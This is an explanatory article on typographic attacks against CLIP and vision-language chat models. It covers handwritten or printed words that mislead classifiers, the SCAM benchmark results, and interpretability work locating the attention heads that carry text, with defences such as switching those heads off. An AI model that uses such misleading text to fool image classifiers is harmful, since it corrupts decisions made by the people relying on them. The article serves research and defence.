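Networks for diagnosing COVID-19 had similar problems. Li and colleagues cite a study in which such networks became much less accurate once misleading cues, such as hospital tags, were removed. A radiologist may want a system to use the tag to file the X-ray under the right hospital, but not to decide whether the patient is ill.

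### The apple labelled "iPod"

The tag, the watermark and the token mislead a network because they happened to accompany certain categories in its training pictures. A network trained on captions can also be misled by a word that never accompanied the object in training. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with typographic attacks on one such network, CLIP. CLIP correctly classified a picture of a Granny Smith apple, but when the researchers stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on the apple, it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter.

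CLIP's training rewards matching pictures with captions that repeat the words in them, so "iPod" isn't a strange answer by that standard. The word becomes a shortcut when someone uses CLIP to name objects. The Alignment Newsletter also describes an experiment in which reading helped. Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the correct category to every test picture in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

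These errors can involve the meaning of the writing as well as its spelling. OpenAI, where Goh and colleagues did their research, describes a unit in CLIP that responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding this string to a picture of a dog led CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank. The string shares no letters with "piggy bank", so CLIP must have connected the two through something else, presumably money. But recognizing a symbol as familiar as the dollar sign takes no knowledge of spelling.

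### Handwritten notes beside 660 kinds of object

Measuring how often such errors happen takes more than a few pictures. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on a sticky note beside it. Nine people took the photographs, so the handwriting, lighting and backgrounds vary. The collection has 660 object labels and 206 different texts.

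The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, which is a good control because only the word disappears. In the other, they put the word back in a standard typeface, Roboto. They tested 99 image encoders, mostly versions of CLIP and related caption-trained networks. They compared each picture with two texts, the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time.

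With the writing covered, most encoders were almost always right. The handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the words in Roboto by 36. The researchers also tested chat models that accept images. They asked what entity the image depicted, offered the same two options and requested only the letter of the answer. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Word in Roboto |
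|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| CLIP, large vision transformer, 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP, Base vision transformer (LAION-2B) | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| SigLIP, Base vision transformer | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
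| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

OpenAI's CLIP models chose the word on the note about two times out of three. The content of these words mattered, unlike that of the watermark on the cartons, because the models had to match "taxi" on the note with "taxi" in the list. The results also indicate that the encoders recognize a word across writing styles. Some encoders were over 90% accurate with the writing covered. Handwritten words misled these encoders on an average of 359 photographs, and the same words in Roboto misled them on 341 of those. Memorized shapes of single words could hardly work so well for nine people's handwriting and a printed typeface, although most of the words are common and the encoders must have been trained on them in many styles.

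An encoder that can't read can't be misled by a word's meaning, and the full results include some likely examples. One Base vision transformer, which processed about 128 million captioned pictures from DataComp, was 89.8% accurate with the writing covered and 90.6% accurate with the misleading handwritten words visible, so the words didn't lower its accuracy. When the same architecture was trained on about 13 billion pictures from DataComp, its accuracy rose to 98.9% with the writing covered but fell to 79.3% with the words visible. This fits the finding of Park and colleagues that reading appears only after about 200 million pairs.

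The choice of training pictures also matters. Westerhoff and colleagues compared Base vision transformers trained on different subsets of CommonPool, a collection of captioned web pictures. With handwritten words, the model trained on unfiltered pictures scored 88.7%, while the one trained on pictures that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches for their captions scored 71.2%. Such a filter favours pictures that contain the words of their captions, as Lin and colleagues showed for LAION. One model's errors can therefore spread to others when it is used to choose their training data.

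Encoders that divide the picture into smaller patches were generally misled more often, perhaps because smaller patches preserve more detail of the letters. Larger notes also misled the encoders more. An encoder's number of parameters made no clear difference.

A high score doesn't prove that a model is bad at reading, however, because the model might identify the word correctly and still give more weight to the object. The better chat models seem to do this. Westerhoff and colleagues report that in chat models with larger language models, accuracy on SCAM improved together with the ability to answer questions about text in pictures. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0% with handwritten words, well below the LLaVA model with 34 billion.

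The newest chat model in these tests is from May 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do on this task. Researchers were still proposing fixes in 2026, including *QuISE*, which edits content irrelevant to the user's question, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*.

### Whether the list of answers hides what the model represents

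Shah objected to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. He argued that CLIP may represent both the apple and the note, but the list of categories contains no "apple with a note that says iPod", so it has to choose one or the other. A reader who replied to the newsletter went further, saying CLIP deserves credit for being able to read the note at all.

The near certainty of CLIP's answer doesn't contradict this objection. In an example from SCAM, a picture of a clock with the word "taxi" gets a probability of 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock". If the scale that multiplies the cosine similarities is 100, a common value for trained CLIP models, the difference between the two similarities is

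ln(87.6 / 12.4) / 100 ≈ 0.02

so the picture is almost as close to "clock" as to "taxi". A difference of 0.05 would be enough for a probability of over 99%.

Rewording the candidate captions provides some direct evidence. After Shah published his objection, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, sent him a Twitter thread and a video in which better wording greatly reduced the errors. Shah took this to show that CLIP does represent an apple with a piece of paper on it. His summary gives no figures, so it's unclear how many pictures the rewording helped with.

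The wording of the captions also affects what such a test can show. "An apple with a note that says iPod" names both things in the picture, so CLIP could prefer it without representing which is the object and which is the writing. A stricter test would add "an iPod with a note that says apple" to the list. CLIP has trouble with captions that assign colours to objects, so it might well confuse these two.

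The LLaVA results also support the objection. According to Westerhoff and colleagues, all the LLaVA models they tested use OpenAI's large CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images. That encoder by itself was right on only 33.9% of the photographs with handwritten words, but the largest LLaVA model was right on 84.9%, so the encoder must have passed on enough information to identify most of the objects. The comparison isn't exact, because LLaVA's language model receives separate information about each patch of the picture, not just the single representation used to test the encoder, and LLaVA's own training may have changed the encoder.

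But the objection doesn't apply to all the errors. According to the credits in Goh and colleagues' paper, Chelsea Voss confirmed the attacks with both candidate captions and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's representations. Linear probes don't use captions, so rewording the captions can't correct their answers. The horse classifier made a separate decision about horses, so it didn't have to choose between "car" and "horse" either, but the tag still led it to the wrong answer.

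In SCAM, one of the two options was always correct. The question was clear enough for GPT-4o to answer it correctly on 97% of the photographs, so the wording doesn't explain most of the other chat models' mistakes. Westerhoff and colleagues tried adding an instruction not to be fooled by typographic attacks, but it made little difference. This is consistent with the reports about CLIP, because the reworded captions gave CLIP a better description to choose, while the instruction left both options unchanged.

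A model may not represent everything that is legible in a picture. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that vision-language models read only one of two legible layers of text. When a picture contains a word and an object, a model might likewise represent only one of them, at least in some pictures.

Researchers could measure how much information about the object survives by training a classifier to name objects from an encoder's representations of pictures with random words added. The words wouldn't help, so the classifier would have to rely on whatever else the encoder represents. If it did as well as a classifier trained on pictures with blank notes, the words would have misled the model without removing information about the object. SCAM is too small for this test, with fewer than two photographs per object on average. But on the same photographs, words added by computer misled mostly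 the same encoders as handwritten ones, so researchers could add words by computer to a larger collection.

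## Where reading sits inside the network

In the SCAM example, CLIP's representation of a clock beside a note reading "taxi" was close to both "clock" and "taxi". CLIP may process objects and writing in separate parts of the network, in which case someone could block the writing without impairing object recognition. Or it may use the same parts for both, so that removing one ability would damage the other. Park and colleagues found that object recognition improves from the start of training while reading appears late and abruptly. This hints at some separation, but abilities that develop at different times can still end up in the same units.

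### Response, extractable information and use

It is easy to confuse three findings: that a unit responds to a word, that a classifier can extract the word from a layer, and that removing a part of the network changes its answer. A made-up network with two units in its last layer shows how they differ. One unit has an activation o that depends on the shape of the bottle. The other has an activation t, which is 1 for a "birch" label and 0 for a "root" label. The score for category c is

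score(c) = u(c) × o + v(c) × t

where training has set the weights u(c) and v(c). An experimenter can then do the following:

1. Change "root" to "birch" on the label and watch t rise from 0 to 1. Information about the label therefore reaches this unit, although the unit may respond just as strongly to things the experimenter didn't try.
2. Train a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the layer's activations and find that it names the word correctly on new pictures. The layer therefore contains the word in an easily extracted form. But the probe would do equally well if v(c) were zero for every category, and then the word could not affect the network's answer at all.
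3. Hold t at its average value and find that the network starts to confuse the two drinks. It must therefore have used this unit to tell them apart.

Removing almost any large part of a network makes its answers worse, so the experimenter should compare the damage with that from removing other parts of the same size. If a removal leaves the answers unchanged, another part may carry the same information.

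### Neurons for a thing and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists reported single neurons in the human brain that respond to one person or idea in many forms. The best-known one responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. Goh and colleagues found similar units in a convolutional version of CLIP and called them multimodal neurons. One responds to pictures of a spider, pictures of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man, drawn or in costume.

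The researchers used two methods from earlier work on ImageNet networks. They created pictures that strongly activate a unit, and they collected the existing pictures that activate it most. This is how they found the Spider-Man neuron. OpenAI reports that most of this model's units were easy to interpret.

The text detectors in ImageNet networks respond to print in general, whereas the Spider-Man neuron links a particular word to what it names. This is reading for meaning, and the same unit also helps recognize spiders. The unit may respond to "spider" as a familiar shape, so its response isn't evidence that the network reads the word letter by letter. The network could also process words and objects separately in earlier layers and combine them in this unit.

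The pictures that activate a unit most strongly are also not enough to justify a name like "Spider-Man neuron". Suppose a unit responds strongly to Spider-Man and moderately to anything that resembles a web, and a collection has 100 pictures of Spider-Man and 5,000 of web-like things. The top 100 pictures would all show Spider-Man, although 98% of the pictures that activate the unit would not. According to the credits in the paper by Goh and colleagues, Nick Cammarata found that units sometimes behave quite differently at medium and at strong activations. He labelled more than 1,500 pictures to plot how likely each kind of content was at each level of activation.

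A list of units can also miss an ability. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information lies in a combination of many units. The number of units can also be a misleading measure of ability. Agrawal and Dehaene found fewer English-selective units in networks trained on English and French than in networks trained on English alone. They attribute this to the experiment's design, in which the bilingual networks learned only 500 words of each language.

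The "$$$" attack described earlier shows that writing can change CLIP's answer, but it doesn't prove that the finance neuron is responsible, because adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog also changes the activations of many other units. A stricter test would leave the dollar signs in the picture, hold the finance neuron at its usual value for pictures of dogs, and check whether the answer "piggy bank" disappears.

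### Projections that keep or discard spelling

If the information lies in combinations of units, researchers can search for the right combinations, as Joanna Materzyńska, Antonio Torralba and David Bau did in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*. CLIP represents a picture or a text as a list of 512 numbers, x. The researchers trained a matrix W to turn x into a shorter list, Wx, once to keep spelling and once to discard it.

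They took ImageNet photographs, wrote a random word or nonsense string on a copy of each, and printed the same string on a plain background. Let A be the loss for matching strings: the printed one with the typed one, and the photograph that carries the string with either of them. Let B be the loss for matching what the photographs show: the original with its category name, the altered copy with the same name, and the two photographs with each other. The two training losses are

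L(learn to spell) = A − B + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

L(forget to spell) = B − A + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

Minimizing the first makes Wx good for matching strings and bad for matching objects, and minimizing the second does the reverse. I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight of the last term, which keeps the rows of W close to length one and at right angles. W then mostly selects directions from CLIP's representation without distorting them. The researchers left two of the six matching losses out of each final version because the results were better without them. These are the scores, in per cent:

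| Task | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in an ordinary photograph | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Name the object when the photograph has a random string on it | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Match a printed English word with the typed word | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Match a printed nonsense string with the typed string | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

The strings came from a validation set with about 20,000 words and as many nonsense strings, so the projection can't have succeeded by memorizing a list. It matched nonsense strings best with 64 dimensions, an eighth of the original number. On IIIT5K, the collection of photographed words, the 64-dimensional version chose the right word out of 1,000 for 64.6% of the pictures, compared with 69.4% for the full representation.

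The directions that carry spelling seem to contain little about objects, even when training doesn't penalize matching objects. The "learn to spell" version was trained with that penalty, which might explain its near-zero score in the first row, but an earlier version, trained only to match printed strings with typed ones, scored just 1.0% on objects.

The researchers also took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading handwritten notes. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and the "forget to spell" version in 77.2%. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than six points. Some of that loss may be unrelated to words, because this version worked best with 256 dimensions and so discarded half of the representation.

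These results show that information about spelling and objects can be extracted from largely different directions in CLIP's final representation, but they don't show how the network computed either. Even without its text encoder, the same CLIP model could match an ImageNet photograph with a picture of its printed category name 10.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Some directions must therefore respond to both a word and the thing it names, as the Spider-Man neuron does.

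### Splitting the representation into attention heads

A vision transformer makes it easier to trace where information comes from. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the final representation is a sum of contributions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to give each attention head its own share. If head h in layer l gives patch i the attention weight αᵢ, the head's contribution is

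c(l, h) = Σᵢ αᵢ P V zᵢ

where zᵢ is the layer's input for patch i, V is a matrix that belongs to the head, and P is the projection into the space that CLIP's pictures and captions share. The representation of the picture is the sum of c(l, h) over all heads and layers, plus the contributions of the starting class token and of small networks, called MLPs, that follow the attention step in each layer.

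To find out which contributions matter, the researchers replaced each one with its average over many pictures. Replacing all the MLP contributions in a large CLIP model lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the contributions of the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. Most of the direct contribution therefore comes from the 64 attention heads in the last four layers.

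Each head's contribution lies in the same space as the captions, so the researchers could describe it in words. Their program searches a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output, subtracts that direction, and repeats the search. For head 8 in layer 22, the first five descriptions were of photographs with the letters V, F, D, T and X. Other heads got descriptions of colours, animals, numbers of objects, or places such as Seoul and Rio de Janeiro.

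The label "Letters" calls for the same caution as a neuron's name, because the program can only choose from the descriptions in its pool, and the top five don't cover everything a head does. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that a model has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head must encode several. For convolutional versions of CLIP, the paper therefore splits the representation further, into pairs of one neuron and one head.

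The decomposition also counts only direct contributions, so a middle-layer head that detects letters and passes that information to later heads would appear to contribute nothing. Gandelsman and colleagues did show that removing heads can correct errors, but the misleading cue in that case was the background rather than text. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds suggest the wrong kind of bird, removing the heads associated with that cue raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from 48% to 73%.

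### Switching off the heads that carry words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) set out to remove reading from CLIP models. They wrote wrong category names on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, then trained linear probes on the class token after every layer, one to name the object and one to name the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half, then rose sharply, and was over 99% by the last layer in all five models. With only 100 category names in three common fonts, a probe can reach this score from word shapes alone.

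The researchers then looked for the attention heads that pick up the words. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the image patches fell on that strip. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head also attended more to patches containing watermarks or copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures.

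Attention shows where a head gets its information but not whether the network uses it, so Hufe and colleagues changed the attention directly. In each selected head, they gave the class token's attention to itself a fixed weight α and scaled its attention to the patches to sum to 1 − α. Raising α reduced what the head could pass on from the patches, and the written word determined the answer less often. Lowering α made the attacks more effective. Because the pictures stayed the same, these heads must have been carrying words into the representation.

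To build a version of CLIP that largely ignores writing, the researchers went down the list of heads by score. They switched off a head only if this improved accuracy on the misleading pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point. The scores are in per cent, before and after, and the last column shows how often the model picked the right word for a photographed word from a short list:

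| CLIP model | Heads switched off | Misleading words | Ordinary pictures | Photographed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

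This is strong evidence that reading is partly separable from object recognition in CLIP. Switching off at most a tenth of the heads removed much of the influence of words and hardly affected object recognition. In the last column, the three largest models still recognized more than half of the photographed words, so other parts of the network must also carry information about words.

The researchers also tried a much simpler defence, using OCR software to find the writing in the misleading pictures and then blurring it. This gave higher accuracy than the altered models at every size, by 1.7 points for ViT-B and 10.8 for ViT-G. Part of this gap presumably comes from words that still affect the altered models. However, blurring doesn't show how CLIP works, and the software has to process every new picture.

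### Heads for script, features for words

It remains unclear whether such heads respond to words or to any writing. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined them in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing even if the layer's units mix several. An earlier project had used such features to steer CLIP away from written words, but according to Liu and colleagues it didn't identify the heads responsible.

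Their version learns a separate set of features for each head in the last fifth of the network. Training keeps only the 128 strongest features per layer and adjusts them until together they reproduce what the layer's heads add to the representation. The researchers then looked at the pictures that activate each feature most. In some heads, these pictures mostly show the same kind of object, while in others they share only the presence of text, on things such as product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques.

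The researchers stopped the second group, which they call lexical heads, from passing information from the patches to the class token. This raised average accuracy over five CLIP models from 45.6% to 82.4% on the photographs from *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 81.5% to 80.5%. As a control, they switched off 20 random sets of late heads of the same size in each model. Depending on the model, these random removals changed accuracy on misleading pictures by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points. Switching off the lexical heads worked better than switching off the best of the 20 random sets in every model, though only by 0.2 points in the largest.

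Liu and colleagues tested what the heads respond to by replacing the words with unreadable, scrambled letter shapes. Their second method for finding lexical heads measures how much a head's features depend on the patches with text. Its ranking of the heads hardly changed with the scrambled shapes, with a correlation between the rankings of 0.98 in a small CLIP model and 0.79 in a larger one. In the small model, the method picked out many of the same heads even with a plain border and no writing. The researchers conclude that this method finds heads that respond to script, whether or not it is readable.

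A head that attends to all script can still pass on which word is there, and another of their experiments suggests that these heads do. They put 100 different words on a set of pictures and checked the ten pictures that activated each text feature most. In one late layer of the small model, 69% of these features had the same word on at least five of their ten pictures, which would almost never happen by chance with 100 words. So the features within these heads distinguish words, by shape or by spelling.

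The sparse features were more useful for describing the heads than for finding them. Ranking the heads by how much each depends on the text region, measured directly without learned features, predicted the effect of switching off each head at least as well as the text-based ranking that used features.

### Models that answer in sentences

The separation is much less clear in chat models. These models usually pass their vision network's output for every patch to a language model, so blocking words from the class token doesn't stop them from reaching the answer. Hufe and colleagues note this limitation of their method. Liu and colleagues therefore set the lexical heads' output to zero for all patches and asked the models multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text.

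The effects were small. Gemma 3 improved by about one percentage point, and removing random heads helped about as much except on the hardest questions. Qwen3-VL also improved modestly. InternVL3.5-8B changed by at most three answers out of 3,166, although one feature in its selected heads responded clearly to typewriter keys and engraved lettering. As in the two-unit example, the activation carries information about writing but the answer doesn't depend on it. Other heads may have supplied the same information.

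The language model also has attention heads, and two papers disagree about what they contribute. Language models that process only text have "retrieval heads", which find a passage in the input and copy it into the output. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) proposes a distinct class of OCR heads, which attend to the image patches containing the characters the model is about to write. The researchers tested these heads by masking them and by redistributing their attention. Redistributing the attention could improve answers to questions about text in pictures.

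*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) identified the OCR heads and the retrieval heads independently in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL and found that they overlap. Further training on transcription mostly kept the same heads but changed how strongly each one contributed. The papers' results may differ partly because this one studied the transcription of whole texts, which is largely copying. To write out "birch" from a label or from a typed prompt, a model has to find the next piece of the word and copy it, and the same head could do both. So reading in these models seems to depend more on a general ability to copy than on parts dedicated to reading.

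### When the label is the right evidence

The methods that block words in CLIP seem to do little harm because researchers test them mainly on ImageNet pictures, few of which depend on print. In Hufe and colleagues' results, ViT-L lost 0.2 points on ordinary pictures but almost half of its ability to recognize photographed words (last column of the table). A shop that used the altered model to tell bottles of root beer from birch beer would lose much of what distinguishes them, and the ImageNet score would not reveal the problem. Hufe and colleagues advise against using their models where text recognition helps.

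Models with these heads switched off are meant for tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, where a word in the picture is rarely good evidence. On one set of skin lesion pictures, adding misleading words lowered a medical model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4% and did not reduce accuracy on the unaltered pictures. A pharmacy that has to distinguish boxes of 5 mg from boxes of 50 mg, however, needs a model that can read the text.

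Liu and colleagues try to limit the damage by switching off a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. This rule cut the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points. It would do little for the bottles, because their labels would trigger the switch-off. The researchers left the problem of preserving legitimate reading for future work.

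The projections are more flexible because they act on a finished representation. A stock system could store CLIP's representation of each bottle once, then use the "learn to spell" projection to compare the label with a list of brands and the "forget to spell" projection to recognize the kind of container.

Switching off heads could also help show what a recognizer relied on. If CLIP correctly identifies a root beer bottle with all its heads but fails without the lexical ones, and removing random heads makes no difference, its answer probably depended on the lettering. Testing whether it depended on the spelling would still require changing the letters.
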